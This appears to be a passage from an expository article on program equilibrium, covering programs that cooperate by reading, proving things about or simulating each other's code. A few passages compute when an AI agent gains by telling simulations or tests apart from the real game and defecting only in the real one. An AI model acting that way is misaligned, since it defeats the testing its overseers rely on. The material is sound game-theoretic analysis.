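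Suppose she thinks that Bill will submit CliqueBot with probability *p* and DefectBot otherwise. Her expected payoff is 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, if she submits CliqueBot, and 1 if she submits DefectBot. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should submit CliqueBot if there is any chance that Bill will. Now suppose there is also a probability *e* that he will submit a perverse program that cooperates only with DefectBot. Her expected payoff from CliqueBot is still 1 + *p*, but from DefectBot it is now 1 + 2*e*. Under CDT, she should then submit CliqueBot if *p* is more than twice *e*, which seems likely, since Bill has little reason to write the perverse program.

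The gain therefore comes from committing visibly, as it does when Rose can bind herself before someone copies her. CliqueBot doesn't reason about what is rational. As Filan observes in the interview, it never calculates an expected payoff, because its programmer wrote the rule into it.

If the players can read each other's code but then choose their actions themselves, the decision theories again give different answers. Suppose Rose reads that Bill will cooperate with anyone whose code matches his. Under CDT, she should let him see matching code and then keep her own cap. If Bill can foresee this, he has no reason to trust the match. So the program game doesn't settle whether Rose should cooperate with a copy when she can't commit herself in advance.

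### Programs, mediators and contracts

Kalai and colleagues treat programs as one kind of commitment device, meaning anything that fixes a player's action as a function of the device the other player has chosen. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. If the payoffs are those of the cap game, hiring a flexible lawyer gives the same results as submitting CliqueBot or delegating to the mediator who cooperates only if both players delegate, since the payoff tables are identical.

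The arrangements differ in whom the players have to trust. With a mediator, both players rely on the same third party to act for them. With lawyers or programs, each player uses a separate agent and needs reliable information about the other player's agent. If Bill can show Rose one program and run another, her CliqueBot doesn't protect her. In Tennenholtz's model, a computer receives both programs and runs them, so the players still depend on a third party, though it doesn't design their strategies or enforce their actions.

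Commitment devices must also produce a definite outcome when they respond to each other. Suppose two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both promises, because each would have to be $50 below the other. Kalai and colleagues solve this by making each device respond to the other device's text instead of the resulting action. For instance, a shop could promise to match its competitor's posted price, which is already fixed when the promise takes effect. CliqueBot meets the same requirement because it responds only to the other program's text.

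Their folk theorem covers every two-player game with finitely many actions. For each game, they construct a single set of devices whose equilibria produce every pair of average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating, as long as each player gets at least the minimum the other could hold them to. The devices are voluntary, so a player can always ignore them and choose an action directly, and the other player's device can't tell which action it will be. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the approach to players with private information. Conditional commitments can then achieve any feasible payoffs that players would accept given what they know, provided nobody gains by misrepresenting their information. In 2012, Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes took a related approach, using contracts that are written in a formal language and can refer to each other's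 text.

Kalai and colleagues count ordinary legal contracts as conditional commitments, because each side agrees to be bound only if the other does. A contract with payments can make cooperation the best action whatever the other player does, while CliqueBot gives Rose a reason to cooperate only with a copy of CliqueBot. Such a contract can also divide the gains in ways that no pair of programs can on its own.

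CliqueBot doesn't need a currency or a court, and nobody has to check afterwards who handed over a cap. But the players still have to agree on a text. The easiest way is for one of them to propose a program and ask the other to submit the same one, which is very close to signing a contract. If Rose and Bill can talk beforehand and have a court to enforce their agreement, a contract can achieve any outcome in the cap game that the program game can. The program game is more useful to software agents that act immediately and have no common court, provided each can verify what the other is running.

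### How much has to be visible?

Full access to another player's code is a lot to ask, and Wärneryd shows that players can cooperate with much less information. Suppose Rose and Bill can each see only whether the other is "trustworthy", where a trustworthy player is one who would cooperate with a trustworthy player. If both cooperate with trustworthy players and defect on the rest, they get 2 each. If Rose instead plans to defect on Bill, who is trustworthy, she becomes untrustworthy. Bill sees this and defects too, so she gets only 1. She could switch to cooperating with everybody and stay trustworthy, but she would still get 2.

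In this example, each player cooperates on the basis of a single yes-or-no fact, which has to concern what the other player will do in this game. The players don't need to be copies or to know how the other reaches decisions.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result about information that lacks this property. In the paper's model, each program receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. A player has undetectable deviations if they can replace any program they might submit with one that looks the same to the opponent but plays whichever action they choose. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria in which players don't randomise are exactly the equilibrium outcomes of the original game.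 In the cap game, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

To prove this, suppose two programs are in equilibrium but Rose's program isn't playing a best reply to Bill's action. She could submit a lookalike that does. Bill's program would receive the same information and act the same way, so Rose would gain. The original pair therefore can't have been in equilibrium. So in any equilibrium, each player must already be playing a best reply to the other's action, which makes their actions a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

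This theorem implies that a large amount of information can be worthless. Rose might know which company wrote Bill's program, which language it uses and how it behaved in a thousand tests. But if Bill could have written a program that matches all of this and still defects on her now, her knowledge gives him no reason to cooperate. Tests help only if he can't tell the real game apart from a test.

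Between these extremes, a player may sometimes detect the other's deviation. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass call players translucent if they believe that a change in their own strategy might leak to the other player, who would then change too. Suppose Rose expects Bill to cooperate but thinks that, if she decided to defect, he would notice with probability *t* and defect as well. Defecting is then worth 3 − 2*t* to her, compared with 2 for cooperating, so she should cooperate if *t* is at least 1/2. The similarity score has the same threshold, but here her decision affects his by leaking, so she can use ordinary causal reasoning, though her estimate of *t* could still be wrong.

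False alarms raise the threshold. If each of two CliqueBots mistakes its copy for a different program with probability *f*, each gets 2 − *f* on average. A player who submits DefectBot against CliqueBot gets 3 − 2*t*, so CliqueBot is worth submitting only if *t* is at least (1 + *f*)/2. If the programs misidentify 10% of copies, they must detect at least 55% of defectors.

Gauthier also thought real people were translucent, and the cap game shows what his argument then requires. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Suppose two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and a straightforward maximiser fools one of them with probability *q*. Constrained maximisers average a payoff of 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*, and straightforward ones average 1 + 2*rq*. Constrained maximisers do better only if *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/*r*. If they make up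 half the population, they must recognise each other more than three times as often as defectors fool them. If they make up a tenth, the ratio must be more than 11.

It is unclear whether people are that good at reading each other. Wärneryd cites the economist Robert Frank's argument that evolution should have favoured physical signs that reliably reveal a person's disposition, and Paul Ekman's finding that people find it hard to lie without their faces giving them away. But Wärneryd doubts that such signs would stay reliable, because defectors could come to display them too, as with green beards. This supports Binmore's doubts about Gauthier. CliqueBot avoids the problem because it recognises the program itself.

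Duclaux and colleagues measured how much information programs need in one artificial setting. They used eight programs and a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 3. They varied transparency from 0, where a program has no information about its opponent, to 1, where it can identify its opponent. Each program also had a caution level. At a caution level of 0.8, for example, a program cooperates only if it assigns at least 80% probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with under full transparency.

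When information about opponents reflected how they behave and caution was 0.8, the shift to cooperation was abrupt. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it under the replicator dynamics. Full cooperation required more transparency when programs were more cautious. It first appeared at a transparency of 0.14 when caution was 0.5, and required complete transparency when caution was 1.

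Duclaux and colleagues also tried signals based on how similar the programs' code was. At a caution of 0.5, these signals supported full cooperation from a transparency of only 0.07. This is consistent with their theorem because players had only eight programs to choose from. A player may have no defecting program that resembles a cooperative one, so similar code can reveal something about behaviour. If players could write any program, they could design a defecting one to look cooperative.

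The exact thresholds shouldn't be taken as estimates for other settings, because they depend on the eight programs and on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs have to be, which determines how some of the programs play each other. Duclaux and colleagues assumed one answer for their main results. Under the opposite answer, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. Partial information also weakens the protection that reading code can provide. A program that cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate can't be exploited if it knows which program it faces, but if it has only a belief about its opponent, the proof may be about the wrong program.

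## How do programs that search for proofs come to cooperate?

Barasz and colleagues propose FairBot as an alternative to CliqueBot. FairBot responds to how its opponent will act rather than how its opponent's code is worded. It cooperates if there is a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects.

Some cases are easy. CooperateBot's code is a single instruction to cooperate, so FairBot can find a short proof that it will cooperate, and cooperates too. There is no proof that DefectBot will cooperate, so FairBot defects against it.

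It is harder to see why two FairBots cooperate with each other. Rose's program cooperates only if there is a proof that Bill's will, and Bill's cooperates only if there is a proof that Rose's will, so it seems that each must wait for the other and both will defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. All of them at first either gave the wrong answer or used a faulty argument for the right one.

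### Provability and Löb's theorem

A proof system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. Barasz and colleagues mainly use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A proof in this system is a finite text, and a simple program can check that each line follows the rules.

Programs and proofs are both texts, and logicians can code any text as a number. Claims about what a program will do, or whether a statement has a proof, then become claims about numbers. Peano Arithmetic can therefore express claims about its own proofs.

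One such claim has the form "if X has a proof, then X is true". Anyone who trusts the axioms will accept this for every statement X. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that the system can prove this claim only if it can also prove X, a result now called Löb's theorem.

For example, let X be "0 = 1". Since X is false, "if X has a proof, then X is true" amounts to "X has no proof", which means that the axioms don't lead to a contradiction. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this would also prove that 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

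### Why two FairBots cooperate

Suppose Rose and Bill write their FairBots separately and in different programming languages. Let R be the statement that Rose's program cooperates with Bill's, and let B be the statement that Bill's program cooperates with Rose's. The system can prove that both are true as follows:

1. Rose's code implies that if B has a proof, then R is true. Bill's code implies that if R has a proof, then B is true.
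2. If "R and B" has a proof, then R has a proof and B has a proof.
3. Therefore, if "R and B" has a proof, then "R and B" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, "R and B" has a proof.

Each program then finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

The last step uses Löb's theorem, which has a short proof. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* explains that the proof relies on a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L has a proof, then both programs cooperate."

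Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. Together with L, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate. By step 3, they then cooperate. This argument proves that if L has a proof, both programs cooperate. That statement is L, so L has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with first proving that FairBot cooperates with itself. The proof depends only on the rule each program follows, so it still holds if the programs are worded differently or written in different programming languages. The programs can even use different axioms, as long as the statements used in the proof follow from both sets.

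FairBot is also unexploitable if its axioms are true. It cooperates only if there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and anything proved from true axioms is true. Rose therefore can't get 3 against Bill's FairBot, whatever program she submits. The most she can get is 2, which she already gets by submitting FairBot herself, so two FairBots are in equilibrium. With false axioms, FairBot could be exploited, because there could be a "proof" that a defector will cooperate.

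Löb's theorem favours cooperation because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Mutual defection might otherwise seem just as consistent with the two programs' code, since if both defected, neither would have a proof that the other cooperates.

### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot but could get 3 by defecting, which Barasz and colleagues count as a flaw. They point out that a cold virus that could have made its host sicker is technically an unconditional cooperator, yet nobody thinks the host should cooperate in return by infecting friends.

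Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates if it can prove two things: that the opponent cooperates with it, and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the test against DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects on it. In the cap game, the payoffs are:

| | Bill submits FairBot | Bill submits PrudentBot | Bill submits CooperateBot | Bill submits DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
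| **Rose submits FairBot** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Rose submits PrudentBot** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

PrudentBot needs a proof system stronger than Peano Arithmetic to check that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. Suppose the opponent is FairBot, which would defect because there is no proof in Peano Arithmetic that DefectBot cooperates. Peano Arithmetic can prove that DefectBot defects, so it could also prove that DefectBot cooperates only if it were inconsistent. Proving that FairBot would defect therefore requires assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

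Barasz and colleagues solve this by adding an axiom stating that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and they call the result PA+1. PrudentBot uses PA+1 to test how the opponent treats DefectBot, and ordinary Peano Arithmetic to test how the opponent treats PrudentBot. If it used PA+1 for both tests, the same difficulty would return, because PrudentBot would need to rely on the consistency of PA+1.

### Modal agents and the search for a best program

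FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents, named after modal logic, which has a symbol that can stand for "it is provable that". A modal agent's action depends only on what it can prove about how its opponent acts towards it and towards certain simpler programs, so it treats any two opponents the same if they provably behave alike. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it defects against a reworded copy of itself.

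As originally defined, these agents can search through infinitely many proofs, so no computer could run them. But LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, describe a program that works out how any two of them would play. The underlying method evaluates the agents at a series of levels, starting from 0. At each level, a statement counts as provable if it was true at every lower level. There are no levels below 0, so at level 0 every statement counts as provable. The answers eventually stop changing, and the agents' real actions are the ones they settle on:

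| Level | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot against PrudentBot | PrudentBot without PA+1 against its copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 1 | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |
| 2 and above | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, because even the false statement that DefectBot cooperates counts as provable there. From level 1 on, that statement is not provable, so FairBot defects. PrudentBot also cooperates with DefectBot at level 0. If it used only Peano Arithmetic to check that its copy defects against DefectBot, this cooperation would make the check fail at every later level, and the two would defect on each other. The extra axiom in PA+1 excludes level 0 from the check.

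PrudentBot needs its test against DefectBot to cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent that considers only how opponents act towards it must cooperate with CooperateBot if it provably cooperates with FairBot. Such an agent can't tell FairBot and CooperateBot apart, because all it can prove about either is that the opponent cooperates with it.

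Barasz and colleagues describe three obstacles to any useful account of which modal agent is best. The first is that an opponent can reward almost any behaviour. If two modal agents ever act differently against a modal opponent, some other modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects on the other. For example, TrollBot cooperates with a program exactly when that program provably cooperates with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects on FairBot.

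Another obstacle is that an agent can be safe from exploitation by modal agents but not by other programs. JustBot cooperates with anything that provably cooperates with FairBot. No modal agent can exploit it, because modal agents treat JustBot and FairBot alike. But a program that checks its opponent's text could cooperate only with FairBot. JustBot would then cooperate with that program, which would defect.

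Finally, there is a limit to how far a modal agent can reason. Barasz and colleagues define a series of increasingly slow FairBots, each of which needs a longer chain of reasoning about consistency before it cooperates. A modal agent that defects against DefectBot cannot reach mutual cooperation with any sufficiently slow member of this series. PrudentBot therefore improves on FairBot against the simplest opponents, but it isn't the best modal agent in any general sense that anyone has defined.

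### Proofs of limited length

A real program has to stop searching at some point, so DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a version of FairBot, considers only proofs of up to *k* characters. Löb's original theorem guarantees that a proof exists, but not that it fits within this limit. It also isn't obvious that the original argument still works with a limit, because combining two proofs produces a longer one.

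Critch repaired the argument with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, published in a journal in 2019. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement that depends on the length limit *k*, such as "two DupocBots with limit *k* cooperate". Suppose the system can prove, for all *k* at once, that if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. The theorem then implies that *p*(*k*) is provable for every *k* above some threshold. The full version also allows proof-length limits that grow much more slowly than *k*.

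It works because a single general argument covers every large *k*. To apply the argument to a particular *k*, the system mainly has to write *k* down. In binary, one million takes 20 digits and one trillion takes 40. The proof therefore grows far more slowly than the length limit, and it fits once *k* is above some threshold. The theorem doesn't give a value for that threshold.

Critch also proves that two programs can cooperate even if their code and limits differ. They will cooperate if each one does so whenever it can prove that its opponent will, each allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code, and both limits are large enough.

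The programs can also cooperate without being certain of each other. Critch, Dennis and Russell consider a program that looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q*. If *q* is 95%, two such programs both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

### When the benefit of the doubt backfires

Critch, Dennis and Russell also study a program with the opposite default, CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). It defects only if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent will defect. With a limit of 10 characters, it can't prove that DefectBot will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion, it finds a proof and defects. CupodBot never exploits anyone, because it defects only when its opponent will defect too.

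Two CupodBots defect against each other if *k* is large enough, though one might expect them to give each other the benefit of the doubt. The argument is the same as the one for why two DupocBots cooperate, with the two actions exchanged. If there is a short proof that both CupodBots will defect, both find it and defect. The limited version of Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. When Critch, Dennis and Russell asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DupocBots would do, around 95% expected them to defect.

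They draw a lesson for companies and other institutions that can inspect each other's rules and staff. If two institutions cooperate only because neither knows enough to predict that the other will defect, greater openness could lead each to expect defection and therefore defect itself. Before becoming more open, they should each adopt a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will. They could then publish their inspection records and a joint statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement wouldn't be a contract, since it would add no penalty for defecting.

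People relying on intuition would miss this kind of warning, but the theorem applies to programs that can search through very long proofs. Real institutions may never reason about each other in enough detail to set off either kind of self-fulfilling prediction. Barasz and colleagues caution that their results would not be straightforward to apply to governments and corporations.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

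Critch, Dennis and Russell conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proved it for a specific proof system, at every limit *k*.

The proof uses the fact that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot. The proof system treats the two actions symmetrically by design, so swapping them throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

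When the two programs meet, DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot will cooperate, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot will defect. Swapping the two actions turns each of these statements into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, so DupocBot would have proved something false. Both searches must therefore fail, and each program takes its default action, which is to defect for DupocBot and to cooperate for CupodBot.

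Together with the earlier results, this gives the following payoffs in the cap game when *k* is large:

| | Bill submits DupocBot | Bill submits CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose submits DupocBot** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **Rose submits CupodBot** | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

If these were the only programs available, submitting DupocBot would be the better choice whatever Bill did. Although DupocBot seems more suspicious, both players also get more when both submit it than when both submit the other program.

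Duclaux and colleagues put their arguments into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, because arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months, using definitions the researchers had designed. Duclaux and colleagues report that a separate project by A. M. Berns had already put the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues into Lean, but without limits on proof length.

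### When a program has to prove that a search will fail

Limiting the length of proofs creates a problem for some programs that cooperate only because they fail to find a proof. An opponent may then need to prove that the search will fail, which can take a longer proof than the search itself allows.

Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with a program called AntiBot, which looks for a proof of at most *k* characters that it will defect against its own copy. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If there were such a proof, AntiBot would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So no such proof exists, and AntiBot defects. A longer proof could show that it defects by going through every text of up to *k* characters and confirming that none is such a proof.

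This difficulty leaves some outcomes unknown. Suppose DupocBot meets a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and cooperates if it doesn't. This program will cooperate with DupocBot. But to prove that, DupocBot must show within *k* characters that the program's search of up to *k* characters will fail. If it can, both programs cooperate and get 2. Otherwise DupocBot defects and gets 3, and its opponent gets 0.

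Which of these happens depends on how many characters the system needs to prove that none of its proofs of up to *n* characters ends in a contradiction. Logicians know that this number must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of *n*, but they don't know whether about *n* characters are enough.

PrudentBot runs into the same problem. Critch, Dennis and Russell asked whether a version with limited proof length exists, and Duclaux and colleagues built one that still defects on CooperateBot. But whether it cooperates with DupocBot or its own copy depends on the open question. If the proofs it needs are too long, two PrudentBots get 1 each, while two DupocBots get 2 each. Allowing longer proofs for the test against DefectBot might help, much as PA+1 helps the unlimited version. For now, DupocBot's cooperation with its copy is better established than PrudentBot's.

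### From a written rule to a general procedure

In all these examples, a person decided in advance what the program should prove and how it should respond. A more general program would take the rules of a game and work out the best action on its own. For each action, it could look for a proof of a statement such as "if this program cooperates, it gets 2". It would then take the action with the highest proven payoff.

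A procedure like this might give functional decision theory (FDT) the method it lacks for working out what would happen if a decision procedure gave a different output. When the program plays against an exact copy of itself, the copy's output is always the same as its own, so the program could prove that it gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, and it would then cooperate.

Critch sees FairBot as a challenge to causal decision theory and a reason for wanting a procedure that isn't purely causal. Suppose two FairBots run on separate computers and print their answers at the same time. Neither can get the payoff of 3 by printing "defect", because no program can defect on a FairBot that cooperates with it. Yet printing "defect" might seem better for each program, because neither answer affects the other. As with CliqueBot, Rose can choose which program to submit on purely causal grounds.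 The difficulty arises if the program itself has to compare its possible outputs.

However, proofs about a program's own actions can lead it to make a bad choice. In the five-and-ten problem, a program can take either $5 or $10 and should take the $10. Suppose it proves that if it takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0. It then takes the $5. Both parts of what it proved are true. The second part is true because the program doesn't take the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false.

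So if the statement has a proof and the program acts on it, the statement is true. If the program's proof system can prove this, then by Löb's theorem the statement has a proof. The program takes the $5 because of a valid proof that the $10 would be worthless. The entry "Spurious counterfactuals" on the forum LessWrong uses that term for misleadingly low valuations like this one, which can be proved only because they are self-fulfilling.

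The same thing could happen in the cap game. A program facing its exact copy might find a proof that it gets 1 if it defects and 0 if it cooperates. It would then defect, and so would its copy. Löb's theorem, which makes two FairBots cooperate, would prevent cooperation here.

DIMCID, which Critch, Dennis and Russell proposed as a defence against exploitation, turned out to have this flaw. It defects if it can prove that "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They wrote that it cooperates with CooperateBot, and classed this as an easy example. But Duclaux and colleagues prove that when *k* is large enough, DIMCID defects against every program, just as DefectBot does. Any proof that DIMCID will defect also proves that it won't cooperate, which makes the "if" statement true whatever the opponent does. DIMCID then defects, so the prediction fulfils itself.

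It is less clear how often a general procedure would fail in this way. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the usual argument doesn't clearly distinguish between a proof existing and a program's search finding it. A program would take the $10 if it found an accurate account of its payoffs first and acted on it. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* avoids this objection by using a program that receives a proof from outside, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious source can then supply a misleading proof that passes the check. So the order of the search matters, and checking that each proof is valid isn't enough to protect the program.

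One suggested remedy is the "chicken rule", under which a program that proves it won't take some action immediately takes it. If the proof system is sound, no such proof exists, so the program can't dismiss the $10 by first proving that it won't take it. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* discusses a similar remedy for programs that use probabilities instead of proofs, in which the program occasionally tries every action at random. This gives the program real evidence about each action, but the program must sometimes take an action that it expects to be worse.

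The program could also collect every provable account of its payoffs before deciding, so that the accurate one is always included. But according to a discussion of *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, this could require determining whether any given program will ever stop, which no computer can do in general. If the program instead searches only proofs up to some maximum length, it is unclear whether the problem returns.

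*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats an agent's reasoning about itself as part of the wider unsolved problem of designing agents that belong to the world they reason about. FairBot avoids the difficulty because it only needs to prove what its opponent will do and never compares its own possible actions. Its success therefore doesn't show that a general proof-based decision procedure would cooperate.

### The cost of finding a proof

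Unlike the simpler approaches, FairBot lets two strangers submit programs they wrote separately and cooperate in a single meeting, without a shared text, a mediator or a court. Each is also safe from exploitation. But they still need reliable access to each other's code, and their programs have to find the proofs.

The simplest search method goes through every possible text in alphabetical order. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are more than 10³⁰ texts of 100 characters. A computer that checked a billion billion of them per second would need about 40,000 years, and useful proofs are likely to be much longer than 100 characters. Duclaux and colleagues found the outcomes by proving theorems about the programs, because running the searches would have been impractical.

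Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Critch, Dennis and Russell note that two DupocBots would cooperate almost instantly if both began their searches with the right proof. However, the proof depends on how both programs work, so their programmers would need some common standards, which is part of the coordination that FairBot was supposed to make unnecessary. Critch, Dennis and Russell also conjectured that an ordinary computer could run two DupocBots until they cooperate, using existing tools for guiding proof searches, but left open how much the programs' code could differ.

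Language models can write long Lean proofs, so proofs about small, cleanly written programs may become much easier to find. The same may not be true for large neural networks because, as Cooper and colleagues warned, it may be impossible to prove anything about their outputs. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. If Rose submits DupocBot and Bill submits a neural network that would cooperate, DupocBot will probably find no proof and defect, leaving Bill with 0. If Bill expects this, he has no reason to submit a cooperative network.

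## Can programs cooperate by simulating each other?

Even if nobody can prove what Bill's neural network will do, Rose's program may be able to determine its move by running a copy of it. The simplest such program runs its opponent and copies the opponent's move. If Rose submits this program, Bill gets 2 if his program cooperates with hers and 1 if it defects, so he should submit one that cooperates.

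However, the method fails if Bill submits the same program as Rose. Rose's program runs Bill's to find its move, but Bill's program then runs Rose's, which runs Bill's again, and so on without end, so neither program ever makes a move.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a fix in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). His program, ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs its opponent and copies its move.

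If Rose and Bill both submit this program and ε is 10%, each run has a 10% chance of cooperating without starting another simulation. The chain of simulations therefore ends with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that ran it copies that move, and so on back to the real program, so both programs always cooperate for any ε above zero. On average, each program's chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations, which is 9 when ε is 10% and 99 when it is 1%.

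### Tit-for-tat in a single meeting

Suppose Bill submits some other program, which cooperates with probability *q* when it faces Rose's grounded FairBot. The simulated copy receives the same input as the real one, apart from fresh random numbers, so it also cooperates with probability *q*. Rose's program therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. In the cap game, Bill starts from 1, gains 2 if Rose's program cooperates and loses 1 if his own does, so his expected payoff is

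1 + 2(ε + (1 − ε)*q*) − *q*.

This equals 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*q*, which rises with *q* if ε is below 1/2. When ε is 10%, for example, Bill gets 1.2 by always defecting, 1.6 by defecting half the time, and 2 by always cooperating. Two grounded FairBots are therefore in equilibrium if ε is at most 1/2. Bill can write his program however he likes, as long as it cooperates when Rose's program runs it.

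The condition that ε is at most 1/2 is the same as the repeated-game threshold, with 1 − ε as the chance of another round. Cooperating outright corresponds to tit-for-tat's first move, and copying the simulated move corresponds to its later moves. Against DefectBot, the grounded FairBot averages 1 − ε and DefectBot averages 1 + 2ε, the same averages as tit-for-tat and a constant defector get in the repeated game.

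Oesterheld's method can turn any two-player strategy that responds only to the opponent's last move into a program for a one-shot game, and the program keeps the strategy's properties. Rose and Bill can therefore use a familiar rule of thumb even if they will never meet again.

### How simulations stand in for rounds

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, prove that simulating a game is exactly equivalent to repeating it. They imagine a device that simulates two AI agents playing a game and shows the result to the real agents before they choose. If the simulated agents have no such device, the simulation doesn't help, because an agent that has seen one knows it is in the real game, where nobody can respond to its move, so it defects.

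The result changes if the agents in every simulation, including simulations within simulations, also have the device. To keep the chain of simulations finite, each attempt to start one succeeds only with some probability *p*, such as 99%. An agent that has seen a simulation may then itself be inside another one. The chance that it is in the real game is only 1 − *p*, however many simulations it has seen.

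Suppose the agents in the cap game all follow grim trigger, so they cooperate unless a simulation has shown a defection. If Rose's agent is real, she gains 1 when it defects. If it is simulated, the real agents will see the defection and both defect, so she loses 1. Rose's agent should therefore cooperate if *p* is at least 1/2. This reasoning doesn't depend on a disputed decision theory, because the agent's move may affect what Bill's agent later does.

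In the equivalence, the deepest simulation corresponds to the first round of a repeated game and the real game to the last. Only the real game affects the payoffs, but the players' expected payoffs are the same as in an ordinary repeated game. This is because the chance that round *k* is the last, *p*ᵏ⁻¹(1 − *p*), is also the weight of round *k* in the ordinary game's average payoff.

Simulation also has the drawbacks of repetition. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so are many unequal agreements. In an example from Kovarik and colleagues, one agent must accept a defection whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. If *p* is close to 1 in the cap game, one player gets about 2.1 on average and the other about 1.8.

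The agents must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real game. A short program that receives only its opponent's code and some random numbers can't tell them apart, but a capable AI agent might be able to expose the simulation by running an experiment. Suppose Bill's agent recognises simulations with probability *d*, cooperates when it recognises one, and otherwise defects. Against a grounded FairBot with a very small ε, it gets about 1 + 2*d*. If *d* is above 1/2, this is more than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

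### Three or more players

Suppose Alice joins the game, and each program simulates both of the others unless it cooperates outright. If ε is 10%, each run starts 1.8 new runs on average, so runs multiply faster than they finish. A run finishes if it cooperates outright or if both of the runs it starts finish, so the probability *f* that it finishes satisfies *f* = ε + (1 − ε)*f*². When ε is below 1/2, the relevant solution is *f* = ε/(1 − ε). With ε at 10%, a program therefore has only about an 11% chance of ever making a move.

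Cooper and colleagues show that programs can sometimes sustain cooperation by simulating just one randomly chosen player. In their three-player dilemma, a cooperator gives 1 to everyone, including itself, while a defector keeps 2. Suppose Alice always defects, and the other two players submit programs that cooperate outright with probability ε and otherwise copy a random other player. Each program then defects with probability (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), because it may copy Alice either directly or through the other program. When ε is 10%, this probability is 82%. Alice gains 1 by defecting but loses about 1.64 on average from the others' defections, so she should cooperate. Three such programs are in equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3.

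This works because defecting punishes everyone, so nobody needs to know who defected first. In another of their games, two workers can each give everyone 3 or keep 8 for themselves, and a referee can take 3 from one worker and give it to the other. A worker gains 5 by defecting and loses only 3 if the other worker defects in response, so the referee must also punish whoever defected first. But if the referee's program simulates one randomly chosen worker and that worker defects, the referee can't tell whether the worker defected first or was punishing the other.

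Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by having each program work out which round of the imaginary repeated game it is in before it simulates anyone. Suppose all the programs can read the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1, which begins 0.7, 0.4, 0.05, and ε is 0.1. The first number below ε is the third, so the programs are in round 3. Each program proceeds as follows:

1. It runs all the programs on the part of the list that starts at 0.05. They find a number below ε immediately, so they make their round 1 moves.
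2. It runs them all on the part that starts at 0.4. They make their round 2 moves after simulating round 1.
3. It makes its real move, based on the moves from both rounds.

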